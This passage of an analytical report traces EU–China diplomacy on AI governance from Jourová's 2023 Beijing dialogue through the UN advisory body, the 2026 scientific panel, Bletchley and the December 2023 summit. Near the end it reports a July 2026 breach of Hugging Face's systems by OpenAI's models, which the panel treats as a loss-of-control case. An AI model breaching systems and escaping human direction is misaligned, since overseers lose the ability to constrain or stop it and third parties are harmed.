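Neither the Commission nor Xinhua named the Interim Measures. However, the measures and Baidu's public chatbot were both so new that it would have been odd for Zhang's team to discuss AI without mentioning either.

The Commission came closest to reporting what China said about AI when it wrote that China "shared updates on their policies and practices in the digital domain". The remark appears near the end of the release, after the product-safety plan and well away from the passage on AI. The updates could have been about generative AI, data law, online platforms or all three.

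Other Chinese sources add very little. CCTV+'s *China-Vice Premier/EU/Digital Cooperation* (2023), from the service that supplies Chinese state television's footage to foreign broadcasters, consists of 69 seconds of video and a text almost identical to Xinhua's. The Chinese government also published a notice in Chinese, which Xia (2024), in *Diplomatic relationship-building in the age of generative AI*, cites only for the point that China's digital economy is open to Europeans for mutual benefit. Xia, a researcher at Oxford, was writing about this subject and would have had good reason to use a Chinese statement on AI rules if the notice had contained one. Xia compares the two regimes using their rules and strategies, not anything either side said in Beijing.

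The published record shows that AI was on the agenda and that Chinese officials described some of their digital policies, but not whether they explained the Interim Measures or whether the Europeans asked about them. Given the timing, the two sides probably discussed the rules in some form. But a brief, polite description of a new regulation would have been much less useful to the EU than an account of how Chinese officials had assessed their first chatbots, and no source suggests that the Commission received such an account.

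Xia also lists worries that the EU and China share, including deepfakes, disinformation and dependence on American technology. The EU fears that generative AI will help people manipulate public opinion, and the Chinese leadership fears that it will weaken the Party's rule. Both sides therefore have an interest in identifying synthetic content, though for very different reasons. Neither readout indicates that they explored this.

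### Xinjiang and the "recent UN reports"

The Commission did not say which UN reports it had in mind, but Jourová was more specific with journalists. According to ANSA, she referred to a "UN report on the use of AI against human rights in Xinjiang" and called it a cause for concern. Before the trip, the South China Morning Post had written that she would raise the use of AI to watch Uyghurs, and had traced the issue to a UN report from the previous August.

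That report is an assessment of human rights in Xinjiang that the UN's human rights office, OHCHR (2022), published on 31 August 2022. AI is not its main subject. Most of it concerns detention, especially in what China calls Vocational Education and Training Centres. The office studied Chinese laws and official papers, satellite images and leaked documents, and held 40 in-depth interviews. Twenty-six interviewees said they had been detained or had worked in facilities across Xinjiang since 2016. OHCHR found patterns of torture or other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment in the training centres from 2017 to 2019. Other chapters cover religion, reproductive rights, work and family separation. According to VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, the office concluded that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities "may constitute international crimes", particularly crimes against humanity.

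Surveillance takes up a small part of the OHCHR report, which covers privacy and freedom of movement together in about three of its 45 pages. A separate passage describes how the authorities identify suspects and people they consider "at risk" of extremism, and former detainees told OHCHR interviewers about constant surveillance inside the centres. The report also cites a July 2020 letter in which UN experts raised allegations that surveillance in China served to monitor, track and ultimately detain members of Muslim minorities. The alleged link to detention matters most for a discussion of AI, because if software helps the police choose whom to detain, people can lose their freedom through a mistake or bias in the software.

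Jourová's description covered one part of a much broader report. This made sense at a meeting on digital policy, but anyone who knew the report only from her remark would expect it to be a study of AI.

China rejects the whole assessment. Liu Yuyin, a spokesperson for its mission to the UN in Geneva, said the text "smears and slanders China", presumed guilt from the start and relied on lies by "anti-China forces", according to CGTN (2022), the state broadcaster's international channel. Beijing also gave the UN office its own report, subtitled "Truth and Fact", according to Ghana News Agency's *China firmly opposes OHCHR’s “assessment” of human rights in Xinjiang*. OHCHR records the Chinese government as saying that thousands of terrorist attacks took place in Xinjiang between 1990 and 2016, that the centres provide vocational training for people who have committed minor offences, and that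 the region has had no terrorist incidents since 2016. In August 2024, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian still said that people there "live a happy life".

These replies defend China's security policy as a whole but don't address Jourová's narrower question about what AI contributes to it. A Chinese official could defend the policy and still discuss limits on facial recognition or on software that flags suspects, but no account of the September meeting records any answer from Zhang.

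The evidence that Jourová raised Xinjiang is good, although it all comes from the European side. ANSA and AFP (Catterall, 2023, *Top EU official says 'unpredictability' of Chinese law worries foreign firms*) both relied on what she told them afterwards. The advance briefing and the Commission's phrase about UN reports fit her account. It is harder to tell how long she spent on the subject or how bluntly she put it.

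The EU had already made this complaint to Beijing in February 2023, when it brought up the same assessment at a separate dialogue on human rights, according to EEAS's *China* (2023), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service. It brought up the assessment again at the UN Human Rights Council on 26 September, eight days after the digital dialogue. The European Union's *EU Statement at UNHRC54* (2023) lists "widespread surveillance, tracking and control measures" among the EU's concerns. On 18 September, unlike on those two occasions, Jourová made the point as part of a conversation about AI.

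Jourová gave two quite different messages about AI on the same trip. She treated China as a country whose help the world needed with extreme risks, but when discussing Xinjiang she treated its government as one of those misusing AI. Both positions are reasonable, and she would have faced criticism at home if she had discussed AI with Beijing without raising Xinjiang. But the Commission put only the human rights message in its press release, so the official European record omits the one about extreme risks.

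### Jourová on data law and rivalry

Jourová spoke to reporters in Beijing on 19 September, and much of the coverage was about data law. The day before, at a lunch with the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, members had briefed her on data transfers, public procurement, national security rules, the trade deficit and a general lack of predictability, according to the European Chamber's *Luncheon with Vice-President Jourova* (2023).

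Her main example was the term "important data". According to Portugal Global, the Portuguese trade agency, Chinese rules from 2022 require a company to get security approval before sending such data abroad, but the authorities had defined the term only vaguely. A European carmaker with a test track in China, for example, might not know whether its engineers in Germany may look at the results. Jourová also complained about delays. "I think it's 45 days for one process", she said, adding that it often took much longer. According to Catterall, she was also worried about the "unpredictability" of regulators' decisions.

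She told reporters that "nobody is criticising the Chinese laws", but that European companies wanted them to be clear and relatively easy to follow. She promised to come back to the Chinese authorities with a proposal for "some kind of information link" to help businesses understand the rules, according to Reuters' *EU says lack of clarity in China's data laws is concerning* (2023). This was easier for Beijing to grant than a change in the law.

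In its press release, the Commission had blamed "recent legislation" for the companies' difficulties without naming it. Reuters pointed that day to the counter-espionage law, which China had widened in July to ban transfers of any information related to national security. China's commerce ministry had tried to reassure foreign companies about the law in late July by briefing foreign chambers of commerce and 30 companies and promising a fair, transparent and predictable business environment. Jourová's remarks suggest that the rules on exporting data worried her at least as much as the counter-espionage law.

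Data law also affected what the two sides could do together on AI. Before they could exchange detailed results from tests of AI models, someone would have had to decide whether those results were "important data" or touched on national security. Because the definitions were so vague, a cautious Chinese company or laboratory would probably have kept its results in China.

The EU describes China as a partner, a competitor and a systemic rival, the last because China promotes a different model of government. Jourová said that systemic rivalry had become the most prominent of the three in the digital field. She added that Europe and China should keep communicating where they disagree, and that the EU did not want to "de-couple" from China. Beijing had already rejected the distinction between decoupling and de-risking. In June a foreign ministry spokesperson said that anyone trying to de-risk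 against China was "getting their target wrong".

If rivalry dominated digital policy in general, cooperation on AI risk would have to be an exception. This is possible, because a country can want its rival's AI models to be safe for the same reason it wants its rival's nuclear power stations to be safe. But officials on both sides would have needed a clear decision from their superiors to treat AI risk separately, and neither readout contains one.

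### The results of the day

The two readouts and later official texts give four results:

1. The Commission's department for justice and consumers and China's customs administration signed the action plan on the safety of products sold online, according to Digital Policy Alert's *EU-China action plan on the safety of products sold online*.
2. The two sides agreed to resume the ICT Dialogue at technical level.
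3. They passed the dispute over industrial data to the High-level Economic Dialogue, where they would look for "concrete solutions".
4. They agreed, according to Xinhua, to strengthen exchanges and foster a fair environment for the digital economy.

None of the four is about AI. The ICT Dialogue could have covered it, but the Commission announced no plan for that. In the press release, Breton linked the dialogue's return to reciprocity and access to the Chinese market.

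On the third result, the Commission wrote on 18 September only that it had conveyed its concern about industrial data and that discussions would continue. A week later, after the economic dialogue, it welcomed an "agreement" that Jourová and Zhang had reached on 18 September to make cross-border flows of non-personal data easier. Officials may have settled the matter too late for the first press release, or they may have started calling a promise to keep talking an agreement once the economic dialogue had gone well. An AI agreement could in theory have been announced late in the same way, but the Commission's later text doesn't mention AI.

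The delegations may also have had little time for AI. Diplomats told Xia that EU–China meetings often last three hours, but that interpretation leaves about 45 minutes for effective discussion. Neither side published the length of the September dialogue. If it followed that pattern, and the delegations divided the time evenly among the five subjects on either side's list, they spent about nine minutes on AI. Each side could have stated a position in that time, but they could hardly have compared the AI Act with the Interim Measures.

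Product safety made more progress than AI because officials had done the work beforehand. The South China Morning Post reported before Jourová left for Beijing that the signing was expected. Neither topic was new, since both had been on the agenda of the first dialogue in 2020. But on product safety, the two administrations had a specific problem to work on, unsafe toys and chargers, and each had an office responsible for it. On AI, the Commission's usual Chinese partner was not the main regulator.

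According to ANSA, Jourová told reporters that both sides had agreed to contribute to the process set out by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who had promised to create an advisory body on AI. Neither readout lists this agreement among the results. In the Commission's release, only the EU promises to contribute, and Xinhua doesn't mention any such promise. Even if Zhang did agree, he committed China only to taking part in the UN's work, which it could do without any further contact with the EU.

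## Jourová's proposal to discuss extreme AI risks and an international panel

Von der Leyen proposed an international panel on AI twice in the eight days before Jourová met Zhang, although others had suggested similar bodies earlier that year. At the G20 summit in New Delhi on 10 September 2023, she told other leaders that AI needed a body similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments (von der Leyen, 2023, *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*). She repeated the idea to the European Parliament on 13 September, where she said she wanted scientists, technology companies and independent experts to assess AI's risks and benefits together (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She also read out a one-sentence statement from May 2023, in which hundreds of AI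 developers and academics had said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The two speeches differed on who would be involved. In New Delhi, she said the effort would eventually have to reach the wider UN membership. In Parliament, she spoke of Europe acting with "partners" and building on the G7's Hiroshima Process. China could help shape a UN panel from the start but could join a G7 project only after others had designed it.

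Jourová's task was to promote the panel in Beijing. Before the trip, officials told the South China Morning Post that talks involving China would be useful on dangers that AI developers had raised, from biohazards and cyber risks to extinction. The newspaper gave the example of an experiment in which an AI system for drug development generated 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in six hours. Someone would still have to make and deliver such a substance, but a program like that works equally well in any country, which is a good reason to include China in the talks. Some signatories of the May statement were Chinese, so Jourová could also present extinction as more than a European worry.

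Von der Leyen may already have raised the panel at a higher level, with Li Qiang at the G20 summit. According to MERICS, she covered global challenges in their meeting, while Charles Michel, the President of the European Council, dealt with bilateral matters. AI would have fitted under global challenges, but there is no record that she and Li discussed it.

### What an IPCC-style panel does

In the IPCC, governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. A full assessment cycle takes six to seven years, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

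A similar panel on AI could report what researchers know, how sure they are and where they disagree on questions such as whether models help people culture pathogens. It would not set limits on models, inspect companies or punish anyone. Its main use to the EU and China would be a common description of the danger. If officials accepted it, they could argue about what to do without first arguing about whether there is a problem.

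AI is harder for such a panel to assess than climate in at least two ways. Models change within months, so a report that takes six years would be out of date long before it appeared. Companies also hold much of the evidence, and outsiders can study an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. Von der Leyen's plan to include technology companies could have improved access to that evidence, but it would also have let those companies help judge their own products.

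Government approval matters a lot for EU–China cooperation because experts who write in their own names don't commit their governments to anything. If European governments and China had approved a summary that listed engineered pathogens or loss of control among AI's severe risks, they would have come close to a shared statement.

### Jourová's account of the talks

After the meeting, ANSA quoted Jourová as saying that the "extreme risks" from AI's rapid growth would require "effective global governance at the multilateral level". She described the AI Act and the Hiroshima Process as EU priorities but said that "global outreach" was also needed. She pointed to the UN process, which she said both sides had agreed to support. As part of that process, Guterres's planned advisory body was due to make recommendations by the end of the year. Jourová added that China "has expressed a willingness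 to engage in international fora".

The IPCC-style panel does not appear in ANSA's report. Jourová went to Beijing to promote a new body but afterwards spoke about a process the UN had already started. She may have decided that the UN's plan was the easiest way to get a panel, or proposed one to Zhang and received no clear answer. Her published remarks fit both explanations.

China had already shown this willingness in July, when its UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, backed a central coordinating role for the UN in setting principles for AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China says AI should not become runaway horse*. Zhang Guoqing could therefore support the Guterres process without changing Chinese policy. Being willing to attend international forums also didn't commit China to discussing extreme risks there, since governments can use UN meetings on AI to discuss other subjects,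 such as development aid and access to computing power.

There is less evidence for what Jourová said about extreme risks than for her raising Xinjiang. ANSA reported both, but Catterall, who covered her remarks to journalists on 19 September, mentioned only Xinjiang. Still, ANSA's quotations closely match what officials had told the South China Morning Post beforehand, so there is little reason to doubt them.

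### Why the press release left it out

Besides extreme risks, the European Commission's press release also omitted the international panel and China's willingness to take part in forums.

A Chinese objection is unlikely to explain the omission. The Commission wrote the release itself and included complaints about human rights and business conditions that Zhang can hardly have welcomed. Embarrassment about the subject doesn't explain it either, since the Commission's president had read out the extinction warning in Parliament five days earlier.

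More likely, there was nothing to announce. Most of the release covers agreements between the two sides, EU laws that Jourová explained, and complaints she made. A proposal that received a polite answer fits none of these, and publishing it would have led journalists to ask how Zhang had responded. The AI Act was also unfinished, so the Commission had no agreed European policy on extreme risks to present alongside the proposal.

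The omission mattered in practice because officials preparing the next EU–China meeting would look at the last release to see what they had to follow up. They would find product safety, industrial data and the ICT Dialogue, but no promise to discuss extreme risks again.

### The visit to Tsinghua

On 19 September Jourová and the EU's ambassador to China, Jorge Toledo, visited the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yang Bin, a vice-president of the university, received them. They met experts from the institute, two other Tsinghua institutes working on AI research and its industrial uses, the law school, the computer science department and the school of social sciences, according to Tsinghua University's *European Commission Vice-President visits Tsinghua Institute for AI International Governance* (2023).

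The audience suited a proposal about extreme risks because the computer scientists could have discussed what models were able to do, and the lawyers could have discussed how to regulate them. As academics, they could also speculate more freely than Zhang's officials. Tsinghua describes the conversation as "substantive" and says it was about the governance and regulation of AI.

The details in the account are much milder. Yang spoke about the university's research and its teaching of ethics, and hoped that a forum on AI governance in Hong Kong that December would bring more contact with European universities. Jourová spoke about AI's effects on society, especially education, and about universities' role in AI ethics research. It doesn't mention extreme risks, an international panel, the AI Act, the Interim Measures or any disagreement.

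This is weak evidence that nobody discussed those subjects, because university news items about foreign visitors tend to be courteous and general, and Jourová had spoken about extreme risks on the same trip. But if she did present the panel at Tsinghua, the university did not publicly support it then, and the only future contact it mentioned was academic. Even a detailed conversation about biological weapons would have been unofficial on the Chinese side, because the participants were scholars.

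### The UN advisory body

The UN process was well under way by the time Jourová reached Beijing. The Secretary-General had first proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020, according to the UN's call for nominations, *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. He proposed it again in spring 2023, in a policy brief on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that member states were due to negotiate. In the brief, he also asked governments to consider a fund for research on the "existential risks" of ungoverned AI.

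On 12 June Guterres said he intended to create the body. He also favoured an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). On 18 July, in the Security Council's first debate on AI, he announced that he was convening the advisory body and repeated AI developers' warnings of catastrophic and existential risks (Guterres, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He also welcomed calls for a permanent UN entity and named the atomic energy agency, the UN's civil aviation organisation and the IPCC as possible models. The call for nominations went out on 9 August, according to Moreira's *UN Public Call now open for Nominations to Global Advisory Body* (2023), and closed on 31 August, 18 days before Jourová met Zhang.

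Guterres launched the body on 26 October with 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the UN. The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists two members from China and eight from EU countries. The Chinese members were Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had briefed the UN Security Council in July, and Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing. The Europeans included Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for AI, and Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. All served in a personal capacity, so their work did not commit the EU or China. Chinese and European experts still spent most of a year working on a common text, far longer than officials had in the digital dialogue.

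At first, the body publicly emphasized more familiar harms. At the launch, Guterres spoke about disinformation, bias, surveillance, fraud and the gap between rich and poor countries, and chose not to go into "doomsday scenarios" (*Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*).

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the following September. The body recommended an independent scientific panel, citing the IPCC and the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation as precedents. The panel would publish an annual survey of AI's capabilities and risks, with extra reports when new dangers emerged. The body also recommended a twice-yearly policy dialogue where governments could voluntarily share serious AI incidents that their agencies had struggled to handle. Regular exchanges of that kind between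 European and Chinese officials would have come close to joint work on extreme risks.

The advisory body's participation figures help explain why China preferred the UN. The body looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the November 2023 Bletchley summit declaration, and found that 118 countries had joined none of them. Only the G7 members had joined all seven. That is partly because one initiative was a G7 statement, but it still shows how much of this work went on among a small group of rich countries.

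### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

UN member states decided to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted in September 2024. The UN General Assembly settled the details by consensus on 26 August 2025 in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research and publish an annual report, plus shorter briefs when they see a need, but do not prescribe policy. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days. Its listed topics include safe AI and human oversight, but not the incident sharing that the advisory body proposed.

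The rules exclude military AI from the work of both bodies, although the panel could presumably still consider a terrorist's use of a chatbot to make a pathogen. They also allow no more than two experts of the same nationality on the panel. This limit applies to each EU country separately, so the EU can have many more members than China. The first panel has two Germans as well as experts from France, Italy, Latvia, Poland and Spain, among others, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

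Spain and Costa Rica steered the negotiations. When the Assembly adopted the text, Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed the panel's scientific independence, according to the UN's account of the session. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the bloc through which developing countries negotiate at the UN. It emphasised sovereignty, helping poorer countries build up their own AI, and giving them a real say in how AI is governed.

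These statements reflected a dispute about government control of the panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to guide the panel's administration and have more influence over who sat on it, while the Global North opposed any channel for government influence. The Global North, including the EU's members, largely got its way. The panel has no assembly of governments like the one that sets the IPCC's rules, and its findings do not need government approval.

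This probably makes its reports quicker and franker. Oweke notes that approving IPCC reports has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. But the EU's preference for independence also removed the step at which European governments and China could have agreed on what the severe risks are, so the panel can warn of extreme risks without either side having accepted the warning.

The Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States, which had demanded the vote, called the panel a "significant overreach" by the UN. Only Paraguay also voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to the UN's account, Cyprus, speaking for the EU, again stressed independence, and China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The EU and China both supported the panel, but for different reasons,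 and in that account neither asked it to study severe risks.

### The panel's work in 2026

The experts took up severe risks anyway. In March they elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines, according to the UN's *FAQ*. Their preliminary report, released on 1 July, covers seven areas, including AI science, the economy, security and human rights. Bengio said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause "catastrophic harm", either on its own or through malicious users, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The experts estimated that the complexity of tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). The Jerusalem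 Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science* mentions cyberattacks and biological threats among the possible misuses. EU officials had named both before Jourová's trip.

Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, gave the European Union's statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). He praised the panel and called its independence critical. He warned that attackers could use AI to look for weaknesses in power grids, and said recent developments had shown the importance of sharing information quickly across borders. But he spoke at greater length about children's safety and the benefits of AI, and did not mention biological weapons, loss of control or cooperation with China. His speech was more cautious than von der Leyen's in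 2023, although AI had become far more capable since then.

The panel's first thematic brief, on 21 September 2026, was about the July breach of Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's models. It dealt directly with loss of control, which the experts define as a situation where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three had occurred together in a real system, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The experts did not predict a severe loss of control, but they found safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities. They also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security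 between countries.

This is very close in subject to what Jourová wanted the EU and China to discuss. But independent experts wrote it and neither government endorsed it, so it does not count as risk-focused follow-up between them. The best chance of agreed wording within the UN comes in 2027, when the Dialogue's co-chairs are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Those priorities may or may not include severe risks.

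### Timing and influence

Guterres had announced the UN advisory body two months before the Beijing talks, and nominations had already closed, so the talks did not cause its creation. Jourová and Zhang could at most have influenced his choice of members in the five weeks between the talks and the body's launch. There is no sign that they did, and at least one member, Yi Zeng, was already known to the UN.

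The scientific panel came later, so the dates alone don't rule out some influence. It is also closer to von der Leyen's proposal than to the agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that Guterres favoured in June 2023. But he had already named the IPCC as a possible model in July, and *Nature* had published a call for an IPCC-like body for digital technology in May. If European advocacy affected the panel's design, it was far more likely through von der Leyen's speech to the G20 and Spain's role in the negotiations than through a conversation with Zhang.

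Chinese support for the UN's role also predated the meeting. Jourová may have reassured Beijing somewhat that the EU would work on AI through the UN as well as the G7, which could have made later agreement slightly easier. But her next steps pointed towards the G7. Three weeks after Beijing, she was in Kyoto to launch a consultation on the G7's code of conduct for generative AI, according to EU Reporter's *Vice-President Jourová in Japan to attend the 18th Internet Governance Forum* (2023).

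The UN traces the scientific panel to the Global Digital Compact and the advisory body's recommendations, and does not mention the EU–China talks. The panel would very probably exist in much the same form without Jourová's trip to Beijing.

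## The Beijing summit of 7 December 2023: what leaders said about AI

Between Jourová's visit in September and the summit eleven weeks later, China published its own principles for governing AI, and the EU and China both joined an international declaration on the risks of the most advanced models. EU leaders therefore had more to build on in Beijing than Jourová did.

### China's Global AI Governance Initiative

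Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text two days later as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). In it, China warns of "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" and says that AI governance "bears on the future of humanity". China doesn't spell out the worst of those risks, but it wants developers to keep AI under human control at all times and governments to work together against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. It also proposes testing AI according to its level of risk and managing each category differently, which is close to the basic idea of the AI Act. Any of these points could have led to a discussion of extreme risks.

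Much of the Initiative is about relations between states. It says that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their "size, strength, or social system", and that suppliers of AI products should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to. China opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI, a phrase that could cover the G7, where the EU was doing much of its international work on AI. It also opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, which fits the American limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. China supports UN discussions about a new international institution to govern AI.

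The Initiative commits no one, including China, to anything. It introduces its proposals with "we would like to suggest" and sets no dates, tests or thresholds. China's Permanent Mission to the UN forwarded it to the Secretary-General a few days later in its *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The letter's heading lists related UN agenda items, including the convention banning biological weapons, although the Initiative doesn't mention such weapons.

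On launch day, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had summarised the initiative's "core components" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The summary keeps the risk-based testing, equal treatment, the UN institution and help for developing countries. It leaves out misuse by terrorists and the sentence about permanent human control, so the ministry probably wanted foreign governments to notice other parts of the initiative more than severe risks.

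### The Bletchley Declaration

Two weeks after Xi's announcement, the United Kingdom hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including China, the United States and six EU members, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. It mainly covers "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best of that time, plus some specialised systems with dangerous abilities. The signatories worry about deliberate misuse and loss of control of such models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and recognise a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

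This covers most of the risks EU officials had listed before Jourová's trip, including biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not human extinction. The phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" also appears word for word in the compromise on the AI Act that the Commission wrote in early December. That compromise took most of its language on severe risks from the G7, but China had already endorsed this phrase.

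The commitments are much weaker than the description of the danger. The text does not oblige any government to test a model, report an incident or share a result. Governments "resolve" to intensify their cooperation on frontier AI, to identify and understand its risks, and to act "as appropriate". They promise to support an international network of research on frontier safety and to develop risk-based policies, which may differ with national circumstances. They expect to meet again in 2024.

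The EU and China both endorsed the declaration's statement about severe risks, but the British government organised it, and both could have joined without ever having discussed AI with each other. It therefore doesn't count as follow-up to the September dialogue. It did remove one obstacle for the leaders' summit, since neither side needed to persuade the other that catastrophic risks were a suitable subject for diplomacy.

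The second day at Bletchley was less inclusive. A group of governments and AI companies discussed how to test the next generation of models for dangers to national security, safety and society. *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the results published by the UK government, says that governments plan to develop shared testing methods, lend staff to one another and share test results where they can do so safely. This comes close to full joint work. The EU is on the list of participants and China is not, so the EU was already planning practical work on testing with a group that did not include China. However, *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), an article on the University of Southampton's website, reports that China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, did attend closed meetings of government leaders that day. Nobody acknowledged this publicly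 at the time.

Xinhua reported in *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* that the Chinese delegation used the summit to promote the Global AI Governance Initiative and to ask for more representation of developing countries. The delegation also planned bilateral talks with "relevant countries", which Xinhua did not name.

Von der Leyen's own ideas had become more practical since September. In her Bletchley speech, von der Leyen (2023), in *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety* *Summit*, recalled her proposal for a body like the IPCC and said that later debate had made the needs clearer. She now wanted four things:

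- independent scientists with the money and computing power to evaluate AI systems;
- internationally accepted procedures for testing their safety;
- a standard practice of reporting and following up every significant incident;
- an international system of alerts from trusted sources.

She also wanted the future European AI Office to work with similar bodies abroad, and mentioned two, the new British and American AI safety institutes.

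### The European texts of 7 December

Xi received von der Leyen and Charles Michel, the President of the European Council, in the morning, and Li Qiang chaired the formal summit with them in the afternoon. In her opening remarks to Xi, von der Leyen said they would discuss how to increase cooperation on "global rules for artificial intelligence", according to the text reproduced in IEU Monitoring's *24th EU-China Summit* (2023). Cooperation on rules was ambitious, given that the two sides had so far only exchanged views.

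Michel did not mention AI when he spoke to Xi at the same meeting. *Remarks by President Charles Michel during his meeting* (Michel, 2023) lists climate, health, food security, and security and stability as the global issues on which he hoped to cooperate. He did not mention AI that evening either. *Remarks by President Charles Michel at the press conference* names climate, the environment, global health, a pandemic treaty and developing countries' debt as areas where the EU and China could and should work together. The national leaders had approved a similar list of subjects for cooperation in June, also without AI. Michel spoke for those leaders, so he may have kept to what they had agreed. If so, AI was a priority for the Commission in Beijing but not yet for the member states.

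In its press release, the EU "stressed" that both sides were responsible for keeping the digital economy transparent and open to competition. For AI, it wanted a "level playing field" and respect for human rights. The word "stressed" describes only what the European side said. The release adds that both sides want to avoid incompatible technical standards. It does not mention safety or severe risks in connection with AI.

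The fullest account comes from *Statement by President von der Leyen at the joint press conference*, delivered after the summit. Von der Leyen said that the leaders had discussed AI specifically, and that it brought big opportunities and "big risks". She argued that market forces would not solve the problem, and that voluntary guardrails were useful for moving quickly but "ultimately, we need binding rules". She mentioned China's Initiative and the AI Act, and said that the two sides had "agreed that we should seek to cooperate" on AI at the global level despite their different models of governance.

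She may also have meant her remark about voluntary guardrails for a European audience. Negotiators in Brussels had still not settled the AI Act's rules for the most powerful models, and three member states had wanted self-regulation. The remark was less pointed as a message to China, which already had binding rules for chatbots.

### The Chinese accounts

Xi said that the EU and China should conduct "dialogue and cooperation" on AI and other major issues "concerning the future of humanity", according to *President Xi Jinping Meets European Council President Charles Michel* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In the same account, Michel and von der Leyen hoped for stronger dialogue and cooperation on major issues "such as climate change and AI".

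The phrase about humanity's future almost certainly came from China. It echoes the Initiative and appears in none of the European texts, although the ministry attributes it to both sides. It could refer to human extinction, but it could just as well refer to jobs, education or economic growth. Xi's reported remarks on AI don't include the word "risk".

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of the afternoon, *Li Qiang Co-chairs the 24th China-EU Summit* (2023), gives AI a smaller part. It reports that Li proposed a "digital partnership" but does not record him saying anything about AI. It mentions AI only among the things that Michel and von der Leyen were ready to work on, between climate change and "other fields". A long paragraph then sets out what "the two sides" will do together, from carbon trading to resuming flights, and names food security, climate change and public health,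 but not AI, as the global challenges they will address. Xinhua's shorter report, *Chinese premier co-chairs 24th China-EU Summit with EU leaders* (2023), follows the same pattern.

### Why there was no joint statement

At some earlier summits, the EU and China agreed on a joint statement line by line. In their 2019 statement, for example, they promised to support a rules-based trading system. The practice had become irregular by 2023. According to CSIS, the two sides first failed to agree on a statement in 2016 because of disputes over trade and the South China Sea.

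EU officials had given up on a joint statement before the leaders met in 2023. The Irish Times' *European Commission and Council presidents to meet Xi Jinping* (2023), published the day before the summit, reported that senior EU officials did not expect one. Reuters' *EU to issue firm words at China summit with limited expectations* reported that officials said there would be none. A quarrel about AI at the summit therefore can't have caused the lack of a joint statement.

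Neither side officially explained the missing statement, but their disagreements were large enough to account for it. The EU wanted China to stop its companies from helping Russia evade sanctions and to press Russia to end the war in Ukraine. It also complained about its trade deficit with China. China objected to the EU's de-risking policy and its investigation into Chinese electric cars. *EU-China Summit Ends with Protocol of Divergences* (Przychodniak, 2023), an analysis from a Polish foreign policy institute, treats the missing statement as evidence of how far apart the two sides were. Lai Suetyi, a Chinese scholar quoted in *China, EU make strides toward strengthening ties* (Chen, 2023), took a kinder view and saw it as a sign of maturity that the two sides could respect their differences and concentrate on "actual communication".

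According to *The EU clashes with Beijing* (Uznańska, 2023), the EU also held back technical agreements it had already negotiated, including one on European cosmetics, so that the summit would focus on the fundamental disputes. Its delegation was therefore unlikely to start drafting a new agreement on AI.

A joint statement would also have required the two sides to agree on wording about Ukraine and trade. They might well have agreed on a sentence about AI, since both had accepted stronger language at Bletchley. They could have issued a separate text on AI, but no published account suggests that anyone proposed one.

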